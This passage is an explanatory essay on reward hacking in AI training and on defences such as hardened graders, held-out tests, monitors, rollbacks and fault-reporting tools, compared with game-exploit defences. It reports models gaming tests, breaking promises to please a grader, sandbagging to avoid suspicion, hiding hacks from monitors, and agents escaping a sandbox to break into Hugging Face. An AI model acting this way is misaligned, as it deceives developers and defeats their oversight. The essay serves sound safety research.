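Training on a wide range of tasks may make a model more likely to seek reward. Suppose developers train an agent on 100 kinds of task in equal numbers. Remembering leap years helps with dates, so training reinforces that habit in about 1% of rollouts, whereas working out what the grader will check helps with all 100 kinds, so training can reinforce it in any rollout. Turner answered that training also reinforces doing the tasks, and that an interest in reward is only one possible cause of the same actions.

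The other condition is what the model has learned before reinforcement learning starts. Turner's robot begins with no thoughts about buttons, but a language model has already been trained on text about graders, tests and reward. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. Such a model may already reason, in some rollouts, about what the tests will check. If those rollouts score above average, training will make this reasoning more common.

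There are signs that models seek reward as players seek gold. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated. But a model may mention its grader only as a stock phrase for doing well, or may track the grader without writing about it, so researchers need a test that doesn't rely on what the model writes.

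### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by giving models false beliefs that put the grader in conflict with someone else.

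The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, began with harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotes. They generated about 4,600 documents, including style guides and news articles, describing a world in which OpenAI's automated grader prefers single quotes. A matching set described users who prefer double quotes. They trained one copy of a model on both sets and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

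gap = S(grader prefers single, users prefer double) − S(grader prefers double, users prefer single)

where S is the share of programs that use mostly single quotes. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The opposing preference is needed because a helpful model might otherwise reasonably guess that users like whatever the grader likes, as models did in early experiments with only one preference. The researchers put the beliefs in training documents instead of the prompt because a model that reads an odd preference in a prompt may disbelieve it or suspect a test.

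They applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of a model saved at successive points in training, from the run that gave OpenAI's o3 its reasoning ability. These checkpoints had no safety training. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more strongly late in training than early in all three cases. When they set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. So the model had become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to anything it read.

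The effect was largest in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
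|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke promises at about the same rate before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

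Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that had learned to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents mentioned none of the exploits these models had practised, so the models had apparently learned something more general than those specific exploits, though to very different degrees.

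The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and on two of the four main coding evaluations the increase was small or uncertain. Training a model on thousands of documents may also change more than the intended belief. The researchers concluded that the trend did not arise just because late checkpoints absorbed or recalled the documents better. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, their rates of promise-breaking don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

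These results conflict with Turner's argument less than they seem to. By his definition, an agent optimises reward if it would reliably rather get the reward without finishing the task than finish the task without getting the reward. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise to finish the task, so it never faced that choice. Højmark and colleagues measured whether a model's beliefs about the grader change what it does, which is a weaker test. Their definition deliberately leaves open whether a model values approval for its own sake or for some further purpose, as a player values gold for the sword it buys. But the results count against the view that training leaves only fixed habits, because a fixed habit would not change with the model's beliefs about the grader.

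Some models also seem to consider the risk of getting caught, as a player does when he spreads copied gold over several accounts. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Whether models know that an exploit is forbidden

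The players who argued over whether the doll trade was cheating understood what the other side meant, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that the agent playing CoastRunners had no general knowledge of races or of how people meant it to play, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

Language models can often tell when an exploit goes against the user's intention. In one METR task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program but planned instead to find the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. METR asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

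METR then tried telling o3 not to cheat, running one task 20 times with each wording. With the original prompt, o3 planned to reward hack in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when the prompt described the work as part of research on Alzheimer's disease and asked for no shortcuts.

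None of the wordings in the experiment came close to stopping the behaviour. The 95% is 19 runs out of 20, compared with 16 for the original prompt. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, so the result doesn't show that the request backfired.

That was one model and one task in 2025, and newer results are better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models from several companies on eight exploitable tasks. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer service agent could protect its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. Explicitly forbidding the exploit reduced its use by every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely used the exploits to begin with. Use fell almost to zero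 in the sales task but changed much less on programming problems with a faulty test.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that developers usually can't forbid an exploit so precisely, because they don't know about it yet. General warnings have mixed effects. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that with an added instruction against hacking, Mythos Preview's hacking rate on impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20%, and the older Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24% to 31.6%. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, a change of wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating. Instructions clearly matter more than METR's test suggested, but how much they help depends on the model and the task.

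Models also disagree with the people testing them about what counts as cheating. AISI asked models about prohibited actions they had attempted in its hacking tests. The models described the actions as wrong less than half the time and often called them allowed. Some of these answers may reflect honest misunderstanding, but in other cases the model had considered beforehand whether the action would be cheating and then went ahead. A model's answer afterwards is weak evidence of whether it misunderstood or knowingly cheated, as was the claim of "fair and square" from Habitat's doll traders.

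In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-20b to follow assigned rules or hold certain values, then put them through reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable graders. Neither kind of preparation prevented them from learning to reward hack.

People do not always exploit what they can, either. METR pays human experts to attempt its tasks, with more money for higher scores, yet it knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. This comparison makes the humans look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, which METR occasionally saw.

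### What a model learns from exploiting

A player who copies gold in one game may become no less honest elsewhere, but models seem more likely to carry such behaviour into other settings. Rogero summarises a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models learned to reward hack while training on programming tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a later study with a similar set-up, describes one of the available exploits as ending the program with a signal for success before any test had run.

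Models that learned to hack tests became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the hacking required. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

The Anthropic researchers reduced the spread by telling models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still learned to hack. One explanation is that a model learns to be an assistant that ignores instructions when it hacks against them, but learns to follow instructions when it hacks with permission. Rogero notes that nobody understands well why the technique works, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommended it as one of several defences.

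Developers want the permission to end when they remove the prompt, and Khalifa and colleagues found that it can. During training, they told two small Qwen models about the loophole in their number puzzles. When the researchers left this information out during testing, the models almost entirely stopped using the loophole.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that the bad behaviour can return. They trained models on examples of insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona, with prompts that made the behaviour acceptable. The models passed the usual tests of broad misbehaviour but failed when a test prompt resembled the training prompt, even if the test prompt was innocent or had the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably had both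 features, so the problem may be smaller there than in most of these experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues did not find that either feature eliminated it.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revived the behaviour put the model in internal states closest to those produced by the original inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tried marking the permitted context with an invented word for quarantine. Every test prompt containing the word increased misbehaviour, and prompts that negated the permission often did too.

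Teaching the permission as a general fact does not seem to be enough either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find faults. This did not protect the model when it later learned to hack. The result also raises a question about the o3 experiment, which used similar documents to change what models believed. Højmark and colleagues had altered the usual procedure so that models would recall the beliefs more readily, and their documents did change behaviour, so the method can work. But when documents do not change behaviour, it may be only because the model did not adopt the belief.

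Inoculation resembles the way people treat exploits that everyone allows. Players who reproduce the Q*bert glitch in tool-assisted speedruns aren't cheating anybody, and the friend Thacker imitated showed off NetHack bugs in a public tournament. Exploiting a game with permission plausibly teaches a player nothing about deceiving people, while doing it secretly for money might. METR suggested that models, too, may sometimes treat a task as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

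The comparison is only suggestive, partly because there is no comparable experiment on players. Players and models also seem to differ in how they respond when permission is withdrawn. A speedrunner who reads that a tournament forbids glitches understands that they are no longer allowed, but some inoculated models misbehave more when the prompt is negated to withdraw permission. These models seem to have learned to associate misbehavior with the prompt's form at least as much as they learned what the prompt allows.

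### Which predictions need a motive

We can infer that a high-scoring exploit will spread without assuming the model has a motive, because the training update makes the exploit more common whether the model wants reward, wants to finish the task or wants nothing. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread this way.

Selection can explain behaviour that a desire for gold would not. METR's evaluations give a model no reward, yet o3 cheated on them. A player who gained nothing from copying gold would usually stop, but a habit formed in training can continue where it no longer brings reward.

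Finding an exploit does not always require a motive, since random variation found the Q*bert bug. But a model that looks for weaknesses in a grader it has never encountered must have some idea that the grader exists and that satisfying it matters. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the overall rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was about 300% on coding tasks but only 43% on the others. Since the training had included many mathematics and coding problems, the models seem to have learned habits that transfer best to familiar work, along with some more general tendency. Greater skill may explain part of the increase, because before the training the models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to exploit it.

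A motive matters most for predicting how a model responds to new information. Suppose developers tell the coding agent that the three date tests no longer count and that a reviewer will read its code instead. An agent with only a habit keeps adding lines that recognise the three dates. An agent that seeks approval stops, and either repairs the function or writes code that will look like a repair to the reviewer.

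The same distinction applies to penalties. A ban can deter players who have never been banned, because they hear about it and expect the same punishment. A penalty in training reduces whatever behaviour it follows, even if the model expects nothing. An announced penalty, however, works only on a model whose beliefs about the grader guide its actions. The late o3 checkpoint was such a model, so developers could probably have deterred it from breaking promises by convincing it that the grader would penalise this. It would then have kept its promises because it expected a grader to reward honesty, and might have broken them wherever it expected no grader.

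## Which defences carry over to reward channels

AI developers can copy some of the game operators' defences almost unchanged, chiefly the ones that keep players away from the server's records. Other defences work only partly, and bans hardly transfer.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

In training, the counterpart of a game's server-side checks is a grader that the agent can neither read nor change.

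Thaman measured how much this helps in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek six-step tasks such as processing data, searching server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from scattered files. Every task could be solved honestly, but the models also had access to files that offered shortcuts. One task was to pick certain entries out of a 50 MB log, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 instead found a grader file that listed the entries and copied them in two commands. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small model and measure its performance. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file in its place, along with invented results.

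Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on the standard tasks, while o3 did so in 11.8% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the grading files, limiting access to other files, randomising intermediate results and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This defence therefore disrupted honest work far less than New World's trade freezes did.

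The 0.8% includes only exploits that Thaman's detection rules could recognise. A low rate on the standard tasks also didn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the same shortcuts in place, all 13 models exploited more, with Sonnet 4.5 rising from 0% to 1.8% and R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. The experiment used finished models, so it doesn't show what would happen if training kept rewarding whatever got past the hardened grader.

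Hiding the tests completely can make legitimate work harder, because programmers use tests to check their code. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding them cut cheating to nearly zero on their impossible tasks but made agents worse at the original, possible ones. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored most of the performance on the original tasks. Agents could no longer edit the tests, but they could still write code that recognised the tested cases, or redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

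Developers now use similar protections in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes running each submitted repair in a separate environment, so that changes the agent made to its own environment can't affect the grader. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes restoring protected test files so that an agent's edits to them don't count.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) audited its agents' rollouts and had to fix 60 collections of training tasks that leaked answers, scoring criteria or the names of hidden tests, for example through error messages. In 24 collections, agents running at the same time could interfere with each other's files, counters or graders. These were race conditions like those that let players spend the same money twice, and locks fixed them too.

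A grader that nobody can tamper with may still reward the wrong thing. The CoastRunners agent, for example, earned rewards for the wrong behaviour without altering its score counter. Potential-based shaping rules out profitable loops, but only in the rewards that developers add to speed up training.

### Comparing the reward with a second measure

Reward has no expected total to check, but developers can compare it with a held-out measure, meaning one that never affects training.

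Suppose developers train the coding agent on 1,000 faulty functions and reward it for passing the visible tests. Every 100 updates, they also run its repairs through hidden tests.

| Updates | Pass visible tests | Pass hidden tests | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 27% | 3 |
| 100 | 45% | 29% | 16 |
| 200 | 60% | 28% | 32 |
| 300 | 75% | 28% | 47 |

The agent's repairs work no better than before, even though its scores on the visible tests rise steadily. Chance alone would typically move a hidden-test pass rate of 28% by about 1.4 points, so a change of that size isn't evidence of improvement.

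The gap also gives a minimum for unearned reward. A function that passes both sets of tests adds equally to both columns, so only functions that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones can widen the gap. After 300 updates there must be at least 470 such functions, or 63% of all the functions that earned a reward.

Some gap between the visible and hidden pass rates is normal, because a genuine fix can miss an unusual case that only the hidden tests cover, but a growing gap is a warning sign. If the hidden pass rate had risen to 70% as the visible rate reached 75%, the developers would have had little reason to worry.

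*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports a similar problem in training a model to judge whether programs were correct. Since 85% of the programs in the training set were faulty, the model could score well by rejecting nearly everything without testing it. In one run, the training reward rose while the model's accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The revised reward scheme gave little reward for a correct rejection unless the model also supplied an input on which the program failed.

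A held-out measure is less exact than a conservation check. An exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts widens the gap by at most one percentage point, which developers could easily mistake for chance. Like slow copying in a game, it shows up only in a larger sample or over a longer period.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) measured how well hidden tests detect hacking. The researchers gave 154 hard programming problems to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents could read and edit the test files, but the researchers had held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.

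On the 145 problems with sound tests, the agents produced 435 solutions. Nine passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Only two of these were clear reward hacks. Three used shortcuts, such as solving small cases properly and giving a fixed answer for large ones, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three shortcut solutions, all from Claude Code, passed the hidden tests as well. Some attempts to hard-code answers failed even the visible tests, so developers who look only at successful rollouts will miss them.

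Gabor and colleagues had more success with model judges, which read and classified the code. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known hacks. But only 12 of the 308 solutions in this comparison were known hacks, and people mainly reviewed solutions that some detector had flagged. A hack that got past every detector would probably have counted as honest, just as an exploit that players keep secret never enters the record of exploits.

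Judges also do worse on larger programs. On the impossible tasks of Zhong and colleagues, judges caught 86–89% of cheating in short programming problems but only 42–65% in repairs to real software, which can involve many files.

### Repairing a grader while the agent improves

Players often find a second exploit soon after an operator fixes the first. The developers of Qwen3-Coder-Next had the same problem with agents that looked up known repairs. After the developers removed the stored history containing the answers, the agents tried to get that history from the internet.

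Cutting off the internet would have stopped this, but agents needed it to read documentation and install software. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the developers instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget" (programs that can download files). The agent was then told that the action was prohibited. The developers inspected rollouts by hand and found that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking.

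The developers also plotted the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, over training with and without the new blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers with git commands as it became more capable, so the curve for that run mixes programming ability with skill at finding answers. With the blocker, the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the developers attributed to a new ability to carry out long jobs.

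The blocker looks for particular text, so an agent might get around it by building the link from two pieces. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen team, describes a more flexible defence. The team first reviewed rollouts of another model, Qwen-Turbo, in an environment it had already hardened. About 60% of all rollouts passed their tests, compared with 47% of those that tampered with the tests and 41% of those that tampered with the software that ran the tests. Tampering may not have caused the lower pass rates, since agents may have tried it mostly on tasks they were already failing. But 4.3% of rollouts retrieved the solution from somewhere else, and 72% of those passed.

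The team then built a monitor that checked each rollout's commands, network access and edits against a list of suspicious patterns. A match reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched recent rollouts for new tricks and added them to the list. The table gives the average results on three software benchmarks.

| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
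|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor passed more tasks in total, but its pass rate could stay high during training even as the share of tasks it passed without suspicious behaviour fell sharply.

The same monitor shaped the training and counted the hacks, so if the agent had learned a trick missing from the list, its success would have counted as honest work. The 0.6% figure therefore shows only that training suppressed the hacks the monitor could recognise. The reviewing agent makes it less likely that many hacks went undetected, but it could miss some of the same tricks.

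*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed grader can keep working as the agent improves, so developers have to keep improving the grader. In its web design example, a model judged pages from their code and screenshots, and agents learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. The team replaced that model with a judge that used software to click through each page in a browser, and the code stopped growing. The better measure removed the reward for length, much as repricing Habitat's dolls removed the profit from carrying them across town.

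In July 2026, OpenAI made a repair that agents got around within days. Agents taking its cybersecurity tests were supposed to work alone and offline, but they had turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board and a route to the internet. On 4 July their activity caused the system to fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff blocked one known method of attack, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system. By 8 July agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to their tests.

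The people in charge of that repair did not know about the message board, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. EVE Online's staff had likewise received reports of the starbase bug years before they understood it. A developer who knows only that a system has failed may fix the failure without removing the exploit.

### Restoring a checkpoint

Rolling back a game erases honest players' progress, while pausing a training run and restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, takes only time and computing power. Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 100 updates and notice an exploit at update 850. They search the stored rollouts, find that the agent first used the exploit at update 620, and return to update 600. They lose 250 updates but also remove anything else the model learned from the exploit, such as a greater readiness to deceive people.

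Developers who restore an earlier checkpoint have to repair the grader before they resume training, or the agent may learn the exploit again. They also need to restore an early enough checkpoint. In the earlier two-action example, if the exploit already appears in 1% of rollouts at the restored checkpoint and the grader still rewards it, the exploit will be back at 10% in about 950 updates.

Restoring one model does not fix other models that have learned from its outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread this way when some of its answers became fine-tuning data, the examples on which developers train a model further. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality and removed the reward that favoured goblins. Neither step would remove the habit from a model already trained on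 those answers.

Contaminated examples may be common in programming data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 rollouts from a collection that developers had used to fine-tune another model. In 19.4% of them, the repair passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation the bug report described. Many may have been honest mistakes, but in *Countdown-Code*, a much smaller share of cheats was enough to make several models cheat.

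Developers therefore need to record which models learned from which outputs, as a game operator needs to record who received copied gold. They can restore the first model to an earlier checkpoint, but they have to return each model that learned from its outputs to a checkpoint from before it was trained on the bad examples, then retrain it without them. If they have released a model, customers may also have trained their own models on its answers, and the developers can't restore those.

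OpenAI's July incident shows how late the discovery can come. Only in a review afterwards did OpenAI find that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and grading code during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident, and that training had then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed other training runs.

### Taking back the reward

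Developers can also intervene before a hacked score affects the model. Suppose eight rollouts on the date problem produce two real fixes, two hacks that only recognise the tested dates, and four failures. If a judge identifies the two hacks, developers can set their reward to 0 or drop them from the update.

| Treatment of the two hacks | Average reward | Each honest repair, compared with average | Each hack, compared with average |
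|---|---|---|---|
| Left at 1 | 0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Set to 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Dropped | 0.33 | +0.67 | No effect |

Removing the reward for a hack is easier than removing duplicated gold from a game, because the reward hasn't been used to update the model yet. Setting the reward to 0 makes the hack less likely next time, while dropping the rollout only avoids reinforcing it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes setting it to 0.

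The judge can also flag an honest repair by mistake, and a reward of 0 then makes that kind of repair less likely. *Avalon-M1* warns about a similar problem with faulty environments, where a mistaken 0 biases training if some kinds of behaviour trigger it more often than others. A judge that flags unusual code too readily could teach an agent to avoid unusual but correct repairs. Dropping flagged rollouts does less harm when the judge is wrong, just as freezing an innocent player's account does less harm than emptying it.

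*Steering RL Training* compares reducing the reward for a detected hack with dropping the rollout. When the monitor always identified hacks correctly, both methods prevented reward hacking, and the models programmed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Less accurate monitors could still reduce hacking, but lower accuracy was associated with worse programming.

### Why penalties differ from bans

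A ban removes a player from the game, but a penalty in training leaves the agent in place and only makes the behaviour the monitor caught less likely. Methods the monitor missed still earn reward.

Suppose that a hack always passes the tests, and that a monitor sets the reward to 0 whenever it catches one. If it catches a share d of attempts, hacking earns 1 − d on average. Let h be the share of tasks on which an honest attempt succeeds. Training then favours honest work only if

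1 − d < h

To make hacking unprofitable, the monitor has to catch more than half of the hacks if the agent can solve half of its tasks honestly, and more than 95% if the agent can solve only one in 20. The judges that caught at most 65% of cheating in repairs to real software would make hacking unprofitable only where honest attempts succeed more than 35% of the time. Developers can deter hacking on harder tasks by subtracting points for each detected hack, but they would then also penalize honest work that the monitor flags by mistake.

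Now suppose there are two hacks, one obvious and one concealed, and that honest attempts succeed half the time. The monitor catches 90% of obvious hacks and 10% of concealed ones. The obvious hack then earns 0.1 on average, honest work 0.5 and the concealed hack 0.9. Without the monitor, both hacks would have earned 1, so training would not have favoured concealment. With the monitor, training favours the concealed hack over both alternatives, provided the agent ever tries it.

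According to Rogero, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising models for signs of hacking in their written reasoning can teach them to hide those signs while still hacking.

This is a particular problem for monitors that read a model's reasoning, because a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Reasoning is an incomplete guide even when nobody penalises it. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 28% of the exploits by models with readable reasoning came without any explicit justification. Commands are harder to hide, because an agent must use one to download an answer. This may help explain the Qwen team's success with penalties, though the penalties could also have taught the agent to use commands missing from the monitor's list.

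Developers can avoid some of the risk by using a monitor only to find faults in the environment. If they read a suspicious rollout, discard it and repair the grader, they never reward the agent for looking innocent. But they still select for concealment if they keep changing the training until the monitor stops flagging rollouts.

### Paying for bug reports

Some software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting faults. A game operator could offer bounties that compete with the profit from keeping an exploit secret. Similarly, training could reward an agent for reporting a faulty test instead of exploiting it.

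In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested part of this idea. She gave eight recent models the nine *EvilGenie* problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct answers. In some conditions, the models had a tool for reporting the fault, a written policy against hard-coding answers and editing tests, or both. Each condition included 360 attempts.

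| Condition | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

With both, six of the eight models stopped hacking completely, and the remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. The share of problems that agents solved did not change detectably. Of the 154 reports the agents filed, 153 correctly identified the fault.

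The agents often noticed the faults without the tool. Across all the conditions, including a fifth with only a short added instruction, another model found concerns about the tests in the agents' reasoning or code comments in 44% of attempts. Like Habitat's doll traders, the agents could have reported the problem but usually didn't, mentioning such a concern in their final answer in only 12% of attempts.

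Gomez points out that the prompt also told agents it was always better to report than to game the tests. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this advice rather than the tool. Zhong and colleagues found a similar benefit from letting agents stop and ask for human help. This reduced GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

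Neither experiment tested a bounty, because the agents earned nothing for a report. According to Gomez, OpenAI has proposed rewarding agents during training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. *RLVR that rewards red teaming the training environment*, a forum post, proposes showing the agent its score after it finishes a task and letting it either keep the score or report that it was too high. A correct report would earn more than the exploit, and a false one would reduce the agent's reward. The post does not test the idea.

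The main difficulty is checking the reports. People could check them, but a training run produces many rollouts at once, and pausing for each report would be slow. If a model checked them, the agent might learn to write reports that fool it, which would be another form of reward hacking. One commenter suggested giving the agent's instructions to a weaker model and checking whether the weaker model's score rises. This would catch invented exploits, but it wouldn't show whether a method that raises the score is cheating or a good idea.

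An agent might also create a fault in order to report it. A player can't usually change a game's code to claim a bounty, but a coding agent with access to the test files might be able to break a test. Developers would need to confirm that the fault existed before the rollout began.

Another commenter objected that announcing a bigger reward might not change what the agent does, because models don't necessarily seek reward. Training could still make reports more common, but only after the agent had filed some in rollouts that earned more than its others. Gomez's results suggest that most models would file those first reports if given a reporting tool and a clear policy.

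Developers can also look for faults before training starts, as game studios do with their own testers. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using a separate "hack agent" to search the model's training environments for leaks and weaknesses. The agent in training then has fewer faults to exploit, though it may still find some that the hack agent missed.

### The defences compared

"In part" means that the method helps but loses something that made it effective in games.

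| Game defence | Counterpart in training | Does it carry over? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server-side checks | A grader the agent can't read or change | Yes | The grader may still reward the wrong thing |
| Locks against race conditions | Locks on files and graders that agents share | Yes | Developers have to find everything that agents share |
| Prices that allow no profitable loop | Potential-based shaping | Yes, for added rewards | It can't correct the main reward |
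| Conservation check | Held-out tests | In part | There is no exact total, and the tests are also a proxy |
| Reviewing suspicious accounts | Model judges that read rollouts | In part | They miss more cheating in larger programs |
| Patching an exploit | Blocking a route or improving the grader | In part | The agent may find another route as it improves |
| Rollback | Restoring a checkpoint | In part | It doesn't reach other models that learned from the outputs |
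| Removing copied money | Setting a hack's reward to 0 or dropping the rollout | In part | It depends on detecting the hack before the update |
| Bans | Penalties for detected hacking | No | They can favour concealed hacks |
| Bug bounties | Rewards for reporting faults | In part | Reporting tools help, but rewards for reports are untested |
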